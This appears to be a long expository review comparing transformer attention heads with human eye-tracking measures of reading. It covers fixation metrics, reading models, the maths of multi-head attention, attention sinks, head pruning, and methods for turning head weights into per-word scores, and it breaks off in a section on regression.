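# Attention heads in transformers and human reading: what eye-tracking studies show

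## Attention in reading and attention in a transformer

Readers' eyes stop on some words, pass over others and sometimes go back. Psychologists have recorded these movements since the late nineteenth century and use them as a sign of where a reader's attention is. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, contain an operation also called attention. For every word in a text, it computes weights that set how much information to take from each of the other words. Researchers can measure how well these weights agree with the time readers spend looking at each word. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020) describe *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension* as the first systematic comparison of this kind for people and models answering questions about a text.

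### How the eyes move in reading

The eyes cross a page in jumps, called saccades, and rest on one spot between them. Readers take in words only during these rests, called fixations. A saccade lasts 20 to 80 milliseconds, during which the eye is effectively blind, according to the background section of *EMTeC*, a corpus of eye movements on machine-written texts. Rayner's *Eye Movements in Reading* gives the usual benchmark figures. An average fixation lasts 200 to 250 milliseconds, and an average saccade covers seven to nine letters. Readers skip 25 to 30 per cent of words, and 10 to 15 per cent of the time they jump back to earlier text (a look-back).

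Some of these numbers differ in newer data. In *OneStop*, Berzak, Malmaud and colleagues (2025) recorded the eye movements of 360 native English speakers reading newspaper articles. The readers skipped 36 per cent of words, and 23 per cent of their jumps went backward. The skipping rate probably depends on the kind of text. Readers of a whole novel in another corpus skipped 39 per cent of words, while readers of isolated sentences in a third skipped 26 per cent.

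Researchers turn the record of fixations into numbers for each word so that they can compare gaze with other data. Four of these measures recur in studies of transformers.

| Measure | Definition | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| First fixation duration | Length of the first fixation on the word | Early processing, mainly recognising the word |
| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word from first arrival until the eyes leave it | Recognition, with some influence of context |
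| Total reading time | All fixations on the word, rereading included | Early processing plus later integration and repair |
| Count of rereadings | How often the eyes come back to the word | Late processing, such as reanalysis |

Suppose a reader looks at the word "solicitor" for 210 milliseconds, shifts to its second half for 140, reads on, and later returns to it for 180. The first fixation duration is 210 milliseconds, the gaze duration 350 and the total reading time 530, with one rereading. In OneStop the averages were 194, 215 and 307 milliseconds, so roughly 30 per cent of the time on a word came from later visits. Berzak and colleagues left unfixated words out of these averages. Every study has to decide how to treat such words, because they have no first fixation.

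The interpretations in the table are only approximate. *Through the Looking Glass* (Velichkovsky, Mukhin and colleagues, 2026), a review of eye tracking as a benchmark for language models, describes the division between early and late measures as "probabilistic rather than absolute", meaning that no single measure picks out one mental process.

Readers look longer at long, rare and unpredictable words, and are most likely to skip short, common and predictable ones. The standard measure of predictability is surprisal, the negative log probability of a word given the preceding words, which Berzak and colleagues estimated with the language model GPT-2. In their data, each extra letter was associated with increases of 3.5 milliseconds in gaze duration and 12.7 milliseconds in total reading time. For each extra unit of surprisal, the increases were 2.3 and 6.7 milliseconds. Anyone who finds a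 correlation between a model's attention weights and reading times therefore has to check whether length, frequency and surprisal already explain it.

### Attention without eye movement

An eye tracker records overt attention, which is visible in where the eyes point. People can also shift attention without moving their eyes, which psychologists call covert attention. In the classic experiment, a participant stares at a central point while a cue marks a place off to one side. Lindsay (2020) reports in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* that participants do worse when the target then appears somewhere other than the cued place, even though their eyes never move.

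Readers also use covert attention in ordinary reading, taking in some text at places where the eye tracker records no gaze. During a fixation, readers of English pick up useful information from about 14 or 15 letters to the right, but only three or four to the left. To test what readers gain from the next word before looking directly at it, experimenters replaced it with another word while the eyes were moving toward it. Readers benefit when the original word resembles its replacement in spelling or sound. According to Rayner, glimpsing a word related only in meaning, such as "song" before "tune", gives no benefit in English.

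The best-known account of how attention and the eyes work together is E-Z Reader, a family of computer simulations that Reichle, Pollatsek and colleagues introduced in 1998 in *Toward a model of eye movement control in reading*. In this model, word recognition drives the eyes and has two stages. When the first stage is complete for the current word, the eye-movement system starts to prepare a jump to the next one. When the second is complete, covert attention moves to the next word, often while the eyes are still on the old one. Recognition is faster for frequent and predictable words, so the eyes leave them sooner. If the reader recognises the next word while the jump to it can still be cancelled, the system aims for the word after it instead, which is how the model explains why readers skip words.

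In its main rival, a model called SWIFT, readers can process several words at once, and the eyes jump more or less on their own timer, which word difficulty affects only occasionally. Rayner saw no consensus between the two models, and judged that neither was good at predicting when readers look back because of trouble with comprehension.

A later version, E-Z Reader 10, added a stage in which the reader fits each word into the sentence. This stage affects eye movements only when it fails. Staub, Wolf and Dillon (2026), in *Agreement Errors Disrupt Eye Movements in Reading Only When They Are Detected*, tested this idea with sentences such as "The editor of the magazines are reviewing the articles before publication". After each sentence, they asked readers whether anything was wrong with it. Reading was clearly disrupted when readers noticed the error. On most trials they did not notice it,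 and they slowed only slightly, by no more than the verb's surprisal predicted. The experiments cover a single type of error, but they are evidence against the older assumption that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. Sood and colleagues based their comparison on a version of that assumption. If Staub and colleagues are right, smooth comprehension can have almost no effect on reading times.

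### What a transformer does with a text

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention operation updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens, in proportion to a set of attention weights that sum to 1. In "the bank of the river", for example, the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" and so represent the side of a river rather than a financial institution. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own weights. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, describes a model with eight heads per layer.

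The "river" example works only in an encoder, a model in which every token can draw on the tokens both before and after it. The best-known encoder is BERT, introduced by Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google in *BERT* (2018). In a decoder, a mask sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights become zero (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). The GPT and Llama models are decoders, as are most large language models today, according to the survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026). Encoders are still better at classifying and retrieving texts, which *Seq vs Seq* (2025) confirmed by training pairs of encoders and decoders on the same data with the same recipe.

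Neither design has the same access to a text as a person. A reader halfway through a sentence has seen the words so far and a few letters of what comes next, which is closer to what a decoder has. But the reader can also return to an early word after finishing the sentence, and total reading time includes that rereading. A decoder never updates an early token's vector based on later tokens.

Developers usually train these models in two steps. In pre-training, an encoder learns to fill in hidden words in a large collection of unlabelled text, while a decoder learns to predict the next word. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on labelled examples of a particular task. Devlin and colleagues needed to add only one output layer to pre-trained BERT before fine-tuning it to answer questions or to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

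That output layer needs a single vector. BERT-type models take it from the CLS token, a special token that doesn't represent any word. The CLS vector gathers information from the whole input, and the model bases its decision on the final version of that vector. *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* studied people and models answering multiple-choice questions. The models' input was a passage together with a possible answer, and they used the CLS vector to score how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers compared human reading times with the attention weights from the CLS token to each word of the passage.

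### One word, two meanings

The eye visits places in a text one after another, while a transformer given a finished sentence computes the attention weights for all tokens at the same time. Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024), in *From Cognition to Computation*, count this among the main differences between the two kinds of attention. The contrast is clearest for eye movements, since the E-Z Reader and SWIFT models differ on whether the mind also processes words strictly one by one. Decoders generate their output token by token, but they can process existing text all at once.

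People also need attention because they cannot process everything. Only the centre of the retina sees sharply, and working memory holds little. Lindsay defines attention as the flexible control of limited computational resources, which hardly describes attention in transformers. Transformers use attention to build a good representation of each word in context, and Lindsay considers its closest human counterpart to be priming, where one word changes how people process the next. Zhao and colleagues do see a similarity to limited resources, because the attention weights sum to 1 and more weight on one word means less on the others. But every token has its own full set of weights in every head, so the model as a whole has no shortage of attention.

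How much this difference matters depends on what attention is for. Some psychologists hold that attention serves to optimise performance on a task, even when no resource is clearly scarce. The multiple-choice study is based on this hypothesis. If it is right, it makes sense to compare a reader with a network trained on the same task, even though their hardware differs.

A more practical problem is that a reader's eyes rest on one spot at a time, while a transformer has many attention heads, and two heads may put most of their weight on quite different words. The encoders in that study have 12 layers with 12 heads each, so each word of the passage receives 144 weights from the CLS token alone, as well as weights from every other token. No single list of weights in the model corresponds to the list of reading times, so researchers have to construct one.

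Finally, a fixation is a physical act. Velichkovsky and colleagues stress that visual acuity and the control of the eye muscles shape it along with the reader's goals and thoughts. Small errors in the eye's aim or in the tracker can also lead researchers to assign a fixation to the wrong word. An attention weight is a number inside a computation. Researchers can read it exactly, but its effect on the output depends on everything the model computes afterwards.

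### Why researchers compare them, and with what data

Psychologists can use eye movements to test a transformer as a possible model of reading. In *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, Mouratidi and Poesio (2025) use the term cognitive plausibility for whether a model that performs like a person also processes language in a similar way, since it may have learned a different way to get the same result. Researchers also compare attention with gaze to interpret language models. Attention weights are easy to extract and seem to show which words a model relies on, and gaze provides an independent record of which words people spent time on. Lindsay warns that the weights do not always explain a model's output, so a match with gaze would not establish which words the model relied on. Mouratidi and Poesio also note that most comparisons so far have used encoders,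 although decoders now dominate in practice.

Most of the results are correlations. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 (a perfect falling line) to 1 (a perfect rising line). A Pearson correlation of 0.5 means that a straight line through one set of numbers accounts for a quarter of the variation in the other. Spearman's correlation applies the same calculation to ranks, so it measures only whether words with more weight tend to have longer reading times, and a few extreme values affect it less.

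Much of the work draws on the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, or ZuCo. *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings of the eye movements and brain activity of 12 native English speakers, who each read for four to six hours. The readers saw 1,107 sentences, one at a time, and moved on at their own pace. The researchers hoped that such signals could eventually replace some of the manual labelling used to train language software.

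The corpus has three parts. In the sentiment task, participants read 400 sentences from film reviews and rated the film after 47 of them. In the normal reading task, they read 300 Wikipedia sentences about well-known people, 68 of which were followed by a question about the content. In the third task, they read 407 sentences of the same type, looked for a specified relation, such as one between a person and an award, and reported after each sentence whether it was there.

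When participants searched for a relation, they skipped more words and spent an average of 4.22 seconds on each sentence, compared with 7.18 seconds in normal reading, although the sentences were almost equally long. This pair of tasks makes ZuCo useful for studying how a goal affects gaze, but the goal is shallow. Hollenstein and colleagues point out that participants only had to recognise that a relation was present and did not need the full meaning of the sentence. Everyone also did normal reading in the first session and the relation search in the second, so practice may account for some of the difference in speed.

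## How attention heads work and how their results are combined

In a transformer layer, each attention head uses its attention weights to build an output for each token, and the layer then combines the heads' outputs for that token into a single update. The steps after weighting can shrink a heavily weighted word's contribution to almost nothing or make it negative.

### One layer, step by step

In the original transformer, described in *Attention Is All You Need*, each token enters a layer as a vector of 512 numbers. Each head multiplies this vector by three learned matrices of its own to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens it can draw on, then collects information from their values. Each layer has eight heads, and each query, key and value has 64 numbers, an eighth of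 512, so the eight heads together need about as much computation as a single head with 512-number vectors.

The match between a query q and a key k is their dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The head divides it by the square root of d, the number of entries in each vector:

score = (q · k) / √d

A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights, which are all positive and sum to 1:

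weight of word j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all words

Dividing by √d keeps the scores moderate. If the entries of both vectors vary independently around 0 with a variance of 1, their dot product has a variance of d, so longer vectors tend to produce dot products further from 0. Suppose a head with 64-number vectors produces dot products of 15.6, 5.5 and 0 for three words. Dividing by 8 gives scores of about 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Without the division, the first word would get more than 0.9999 of the weight. Training could then hardly correct a wrong choice, because small changes in such extreme scores barely change the softmax weights.

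The head multiplies each word's value by its weight and adds up the results:

head output = sum over all words of (weight × value)

All heads in a layer run at the same time. The layer then joins their outputs end to end (concatenation), so eight outputs of 64 numbers each become one vector of 512. It multiplies this vector by another learned matrix, the output projection, and adds the result to the vector the token had when it entered the layer. Attention therefore adjusts a token's vector without replacing it. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel, since every layer reads from it and adds to it. After attention, a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately and adds its own result.

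### From concatenation to a sum

After the concatenation and the large matrix multiplication, the heads' results might seem impossible to tell apart. Elhage and colleagues show that they remain separable. The output projection W consists of one block of rows per head. For two heads with outputs z₁ and z₂:

[z₁, z₂] W = z₁W₁ + z₂W₂

The layer multiplies each head's output by that head's own block of the output matrix and adds the products. Programmers prefer to concatenate the outputs first because a computer performs one large multiplication faster than several small ones. The code in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) computes the sum directly, and *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) also defines multi-head attention as a sum over heads.

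The same sum can be sorted by word. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the contribution of a word j to the update as:

contribution of j = sum over heads h of (weight of j in h) × (value of j in h) × W_h

In a small example with three words and two heads, each value is a single number, and the output projection multiplies head 1's output by 1 and head 2's by −0.5.

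| | Weight, head 1 | Value, head 1 | Weight, head 2 | Value, head 2 | Mean weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.25 |
| Word 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Word 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.04 |

Head 1 outputs 0.7 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.6, and head 2 outputs 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.48. The projection leaves head 1's output unchanged and multiplies head 2's by −0.5, which gives 1.6 − 0.24 = 1.36. The layer adds this result to the token's running vector. Word 1 contributes 1.4 through head 1 and −0.15 through head 2, a total of 1.25. Word 3 has the highest mean weight across the two heads but contributes only −0.04, because its value is 0 in head 1 and 0.1 in head 2.

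### Heads do not pool their weights

Each head in a layer applies the softmax to its own scores and uses the resulting weights only on its own values. The layer then combines the heads' outputs. The standard design has no step that pools or averages the heads' weights into one overall ranking of the words, though many people assume it does. When a study reports one average weight per word, the researchers computed that average themselves.

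The mean attention weight across heads would rank words correctly if all heads turned a given word into the same vector and those vectors had the same length for every word. There is no reason to expect training to produce either condition. *Attention Is All You Need* justifies using several heads by pointing to the harm that averaging does. A single head has to blend everything it collects into one weighted average, while several heads can collect different information from different places.

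Keeping the weights separate also has a drawback, which *Multi-Token Attention* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates with the question "Where did Alice see the rabbit?" One head can find the places that mention Alice and another those that mention a rabbit, but to answer the question, the model needs a place that mentions both. A standard layer does not compare the two sets of weights to find where they overlap. The feed-forward network and later layers can combine the two heads' outputs, but by then each head has already blended what it collected into one vector.

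### In what sense heads are independent

A head's weights depend only on the vectors that enter its layer and on the head's own matrices, so the output of one head cannot affect another head in the same layer. Elhage and colleagues call heads independent and additive in this sense.

Training, however, adjusts all heads together to reduce a single prediction error, so what one head learns depends on what the others already do. Michel and colleagues observed a division of labour emerging as a small translation model was trained. After one or two passes through the training data, removing heads reduced the model's performance roughly in proportion to the number removed. From about the tenth pass on, some heads were dispensable, and the model kept 85 to 90 per cent of its translation score with up to 40 per cent of all heads removed.

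Heads in later layers also depend on heads in earlier ones, because the vectors that enter a layer contain whatever earlier heads added to them. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads remove information that earlier layers had stored. This complicates any comparison with gaze, because an eye tracker always records fixations on the printed words themselves. In the first layer, a weight on "river" applies only to that word and its position. Ten layers later, the vector at the same place also holds information from other words, so a head that puts weight on it may be collecting information from elsewhere in the sentence.

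### Attention sinks and the length of value vectors

A head's weights sum to 1, so they have to go somewhere even when nothing in the text suits the head's function. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) measured where the weights of BERT's 144 heads go in about 1,000 pieces of Wikipedia in *What Does BERT Look At?*. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all weight fell on the separator, a special token that marks the end of a stretch of text. Each piece had up to 128 tokens, including two separators, so an even spread would have given the separators about 1/64 of the weight. Tokens that receive a lot of weight despite having little content are now called attention sinks.

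Clark and colleagues suggested that weight on the separator works as a "no-op", an instruction to do nothing. In one head, the weight from direct objects goes to their verbs, while the weight from words that are not nouns goes mostly to the separator. Clark and colleagues also measured how much small changes in each weight affect BERT's prediction error. From layer 5 on, changes in the weights on separators hardly affected it. The evidence fitted this explanation better than another they considered, that the separator gathers a summary of the text for other heads to read. In that case, the separator's own weight should be spread over the text, but more than 90 per cent of it went to separators.

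Kobayashi and colleagues found that a head can collect little from a token that receives most of its weight because the second factor of the sum, the value vector after the output projection, can be short. They measured the length, or norm, of this vector for every token in 992 passages. Heads that gave a separator more weight tended to multiply that weight by a shorter vector. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the CLS token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and only −0.06 for all other tokens. When they multiplied weight by length, the apparent dominance of special tokens and punctuation disappeared. Word 3 in the example above behaves like such a token in head 2.

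Kobayashi and colleagues also found that frequent words have short vectors in BERT and rare words have long ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, compared with 0.06 for its attention weight. When they left out special tokens and punctuation, the correlations were 0.69 for length and 0.28 for weight. People also spend less time reading frequent words. A comparison that uses only the weights would miss most of the difference BERT makes between common and rare words, which is one of its more obvious similarities to human reading.

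The length of the vector a word contributes is an imperfect measure of its influence. Two words can contribute long vectors that point in opposite directions and cancel in the sum, and later layers may not use what this layer has added. Kobayashi and colleagues partly addressed this by adding a word's vectors over all heads before measuring the length.

### Sinks in decoders

In decoders, the sink is usually the first token of the text. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Xiao and colleagues named the phenomenon while trying to process long streams of text efficiently by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The model's predictions collapsed as soon as the first few tokens dropped out, but recovered when the researchers kept four initial tokens in memory permanently. In the baseline model that Qiu, Wang and colleagues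 trained for *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), the first token received 46.7 per cent of all weight on average, and 83 per cent in one of the later layers.

The first token becomes an attention sink partly because of the mask that hides later tokens. The first token can draw only on itself, while every other token receives an average of several values, and averaging different vectors reduces their variance. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace the sink to this difference in variance, which a few neurons in the feed-forward networks then greatly amplify. In one experiment they changed the mask so that a token elsewhere in the text was exempt from averaging, and in another they directly raised the variance of chosen tokens. Both interventions produced sinks at the chosen positions, which is stronger evidence than a correlation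 between variance and attention weight.

Some researchers think the sink is a null position for heads that have nothing to collect, while others think the model stores information there for later use. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) supports the first view. It reports that sink tokens in diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several rounds instead of from left to right, have the smallest norm of all tokens, as they do in ordinary decoders. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, supports the second view by citing recent work in which the sink carries structured information about the whole input and affects the output. Both views may be right for different models or layers. The collapse that Xiao and colleagues saw does not show which view is right, because heads that lose their null position have to move the weight to real words, which alone would disturb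 the output.

### Specialised heads and redundant heads

If a layer adds up its heads' contributions, a researcher can set one contribution to zero and see what changes. This is the usual way to ablate a head. Removing heads permanently is called pruning. Two studies from 2019 found that many heads are dispensable, though their figures differ widely.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) found three kinds of specialised heads in translation models with 48 encoder heads. Some put most of their weight on the neighbouring word, some followed grammatical relations, and one head in the first layer pointed to the rarest words in the sentence. In a model for film subtitles, that head pointed to the rarest word in 66 per cent of the sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most frequent. Voita and colleagues then multiplied each head's output by an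 adjustable gate and continued training with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 heads from an English–Russian model in this way lowered its BLEU score by 0.15 points. BLEU measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one on a scale from 0 to 100. The heads that followed neighbouring words or grammatical relations were the last to be removed.

Michel and colleagues removed heads from trained models without retraining them. In the encoder of a large translation model, removing a single head made a significant difference for only 8 of 96 heads, and four of those removals improved the translations. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another, they could reduce any one layer to its best head without a significant loss in performance. But when they removed heads across all layers at once, performance fell sharply after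 about 20 per cent of the heads were gone in the translation model and about 40 per cent in BERT.

Retraining accounts for much of the gap between 20 per cent and the 79 per cent that Voita and colleagues removed, since the remaining heads could take over lost functions. Voita and colleagues also pruned only the encoder to reach 79 per cent, whereas Michel and colleagues reached 20 per cent by pruning the whole translation model, including the heads that connect the encoder to the decoder. Removing these connecting heads does much more damage, and the model lost more than 13 BLEU points when only one head was left in the last encoder-decoder attention layer. Even if a model can do without a particular head, that head may still do something useful that another head also does, which is why Michel and colleagues call such heads redundant "given the rest of the model".

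Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) extended these findings to decoders in *Causal Head Gating*. They placed a gate with a value between 0 and 1 on every head of four Llama 3 models and left the models otherwise unchanged. They fitted the gates twice, once with a slight pressure to open and once with a slight pressure to close. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open both times, and interferes if its gate stays shut both times. If the gate follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant. On questions about grammar and everyday knowledge, about 64 per cent of heads were irrelevant and about a quarter were helpful, while on mathematics 53 per cent were helpful.

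When Nam and colleagues repeated the fitting from ten random starting points, the heads' labels often changed. Across all tasks, 84 per cent of heads were helpful or harmful in at least one run, but on grammar no more than 1.5 per cent were helpful in every run. The models evidently contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each perform the task, and a head's role depends on which others are active. If a head's weights match human reading times, a test of whether the model depends on that head therefore holds only for a particular combination of heads.

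A few heads are much harder to replace. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) reports that removing a single head often left accuracy on mathematics problems unchanged or improved it, but removing one particular head in the first layer brought accuracy close to zero. By contrast, Chowdhury (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, removed 729 of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2-XL, an older decoder with 1.5 billion parameters. The model then reproduced 91.5 per cent fewer memorised training passages and predicted ordinary text slightly better. Chowdhury measured this improvement on the same benchmark used to identify the redundant heads, so it may be smaller on other texts.

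Sinks explain some of this redundancy. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies heads that put nearly all their weight on the first token and describes them as dumping grounds for surplus weight. If the first token's value vector is short, such a head adds little to the token it updates, so removing it has little effect. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a simplified mathematical model, in which the network needs about one head for each hidden feature of the data and can do without the rest. The surplus heads must still put their weight on irrelevant words because the softmax forces the weights to sum to 1. A modified softmax that allows a smaller sum reduces their effect.

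*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) proposes an explanation for why heads specialise yet can be dispensable. A model has to distinguish many relations between words, and the total size of its keys largely determines how many it can handle. Splitting this capacity across several heads reduces interference between relations, until each head becomes too small to represent its share. A model with spare capacity can therefore have specialised heads and still lose some of them safely.

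### Designs that share or mix heads

Most comparisons with gaze use models with the standard design, such as BERT. Many newer models use other designs, and their attention weights have to be interpreted differently.

The most common change saves memory. A decoder that writes a long text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens for every head. In multi-query attention, which *Fast Transformer Decoding* introduced, all heads of a layer share one set of keys and one set of values. *GQA* (2023) describes grouped-query attention, a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. The baseline model of Qiu and colleagues has 32 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values, so it stores an eighth as many keys and values as the standard design. The heads in a group still have their own queries, so each computes its own attention weights. When developers convert an existing model to shared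 keys and values, they average the matrices that produce the heads' keys and values and then train the model a little further, but the converted model never averages the attention weights.

Other designs do mix the weights or scores themselves. *Talking-Heads Attention* (Shazeer and Lan, 2020) proposed using one learned matrix to blend the scores of all heads before the softmax and a second to blend the weights after it. This improved predictions and performance on question answering. However, *Knocking-Heads Attention* (2025) points out that this design requires a lot of computation and does not work with FlashAttention, a widely used fast method of computing attention. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when training proceeds in small steps, the mixing matrices are never really used and the model behaves like a standard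 one.

The multi-token attention of Golovneva and colleagues mixes in two places. Within each head, it blends the scores of neighbouring words, so that a mention of Alice can raise the score of a rabbit nearby. It also blends the weights of heads in pairs:

new weights of head 1 = w₁₁ × (weights of head 1) + w₁₂ × (weights of head 2)

Head 2 works the same way, with two learned numbers of its own. In one artificial task, the model had to find the block of letters that contained two given letters. The standard transformer often failed completely, while the new design made almost no errors. The version tested blended only neighbouring words, so the result does not show that mixing heads helps. In a larger test, Golovneva and colleagues trained models with 880 million parameters that used both kinds of mixing. The average score on nine standard benchmarks rose from 43.7 to 44.4 per cent. The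 gains were much larger when the model had to find several facts hidden in a long text.

Several designs mix heads at other points. *Interleaved Head Attention* (2026) builds new queries, keys and values by blending those of all heads in learned proportions, which lets one head produce many patterns of weights. After fine-tuning for reasoning, the model gained 5.8 per cent on a benchmark of school mathematics. *Virtual Head Attention* (2026) mixes across heads during training and then folds the mixing into the ordinary matrices, so the finished model has the structure of grouped-query attention. *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (2026) restricts the mixing to make the model easier to interpret. In one version, researchers can read from a small table how much each head passes to each other head, because a single number sets each amount instead of the thousands used in a standard output projection.

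Gated attention keeps the heads' attention weights separate but scales their outputs. In the method of Qiu and colleagues, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 from the vector of the token it is updating, then multiplies a head's output by that number before the output projection. This gate can switch off a head that has nothing to contribute for that token, which removes the need for a sink. The share of attention weight on the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 per cent, and the model's predictions improved. Separate gates for each head worked better than gates shared by all heads, as one would expect if heads have different functions.

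Without a sink, the weights fall on actual words, which makes them easier to compare with reading times. But the gate acts after the softmax, so a head can put 80 per cent of its weight on one word and still pass on almost nothing. Other designs make the weights themselves harder to interpret. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes differential attention, in which a head computes two sets of weights and subtracts one from the other. The resulting weights can be negative, and a negative weight has no equivalent in reading times.

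Tan and colleagues inventoried 59 model releases since 2022 and found no convergence on a single design. Grouped-query attention remains common in recent Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. A growing number of models, including several in the Qwen series, use full attention in some layers and compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory in others. The compressing layers keep no separate entry for each earlier word, so they produce no softmax weights to compare with a reader's fixations.

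## Reducing many heads to one score per word

For a sentence of 20 tokens, a 12-layer BERT produces 57,600 attention weights, 144 for every pair of tokens. Researchers have to reduce these weights to 20 scores, one per token, before comparing them with reading times. The same model can match human reading closely under one reduction method and hardly at all under another.

### Means, maxima and single heads

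The most common reduction averages over heads and over attending tokens. In a layer with H heads and a text of N tokens:

score of word j = sum over heads h and attending tokens i of (weight from i to j in h) / (H × N)

This score is the average attention weight a word receives from all tokens. The weight a token gives out can't distinguish between words, because it always totals 1 in each head. Some researchers use only the weight given by a single token, as the multiple-choice study did with the CLS token.

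Sood and colleagues replaced the mean with the maximum weight for each token. A word scores high on the mean if many tokens attend to it a little, and high on the maximum if it has one strong link. They also used only the last layer, as several later studies did. It is closest to the model's output, but by then each token's vector holds information from many other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trained a small six-layer encoder and found that its attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer.

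The three-word example from the previous section shows how much the method of combining heads matters. Suppose readers spend 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of their time on the three words.

| Score | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Spearman correlation with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reading time | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | |
| Head 1 alone | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Head 2 alone | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.87 |
| Mean of both heads | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 | −0.5 |
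| Maximum of both heads | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Contribution to the update | 1.25 | 0.15 | −0.04 | 1 |

Head 1's ranking of the words matches the readers' ranking exactly, but averaging it with head 2 turns the perfect correlation into a negative one. Ranking the words by their contributions, which also include the values and the output projection, restores the readers' order. This is a coincidence of the numbers in this example, and a real model may not behave the same way.

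Researchers could also pick the single head that agrees best with gaze, but the best of many heads will agree fairly well by chance. For a 20-word sentence, the best of 12 heads unrelated to gaze would typically reach a correlation of nearly 0.4, and the best of 144 would reach more than 0.5. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) chose the best head in the last layer separately for each sentence. Even with that advantage, the correlations were generally weaker than with a method called attention flow.

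### Attention flow

Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed, traces the attention weights of higher layers back to the input words. It treats each token in each layer as a junction and each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe between two junctions. A word's score is the largest amount that could flow between it and a token in a higher layer, given that no pipe can carry more than its capacity and whatever enters a junction must also leave it.

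The method first averages the attention weights over all heads in a layer. It then halves these averages and adds 0.5 to each token's weight on itself, to account for the residual connection, which adds the token's previous vector to the attention output.

Leaving out those self-links, suppose a token in the second layer puts 0.6 of its weight on position A and 0.4 on position B in the layer below. A puts 0.5 on word 1 and 0.5 on word 2, while B puts 0.9 on word 1 and 0.1 on word 2. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe:

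flow to word 1 = min(0.6, 0.5) + min(0.4, 0.9) = 0.9

flow to word 2 = min(0.6, 0.5) + min(0.4, 0.1) = 0.6

As shares of the total, these are 0.6 and 0.4. A stricter variant called attention rollout multiplies the weights along each path instead, which gives 0.66 and 0.34. In deeper networks, paths share connections, so the flows can't just be added up and an algorithm has to find the best division. This is slow, since doubling the length of the text multiplies the worst-case computation by 16.

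To test the method, Abnar and Zuidema trained their encoder to predict whether the next verb should be singular or plural after openings such as "the key to the cabinets". They then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the correct answer changed. In the last layer, the raw weights from the CLS token had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these changes, compared with 0.70 for attention flow. The first layer's raw weights reached 0.69 without any tracing. In a compact BERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews, neither raw weights nor flow correlated above 0.14 with a gradient-based measure of importance.

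Flow also needs adjusting before it can work in decoders. Every later token can draw on the first few tokens of a text, so flow concentrates on them. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) proposed a correction based on word position, which Mouratidi and Poesio applied to Llama 3.1. In the normal reading task of ZuCo, the corrected flow had a correlation of −0.11 with gaze, compared with 0.40 for the raw attention weights of the model's second layer. For BERT, flow had the highest correlation, at 0.74, compared with 0.69 for the raw weights of the first layer.

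### Fitting the heads to reading times

Linear regression keeps all 144 heads and lets the reading times decide how much each one counts:

predicted time for word j = b₀ + b₁ × (weight of j in head 1) + … + b₁₄₄ × (weight of j in head 144)

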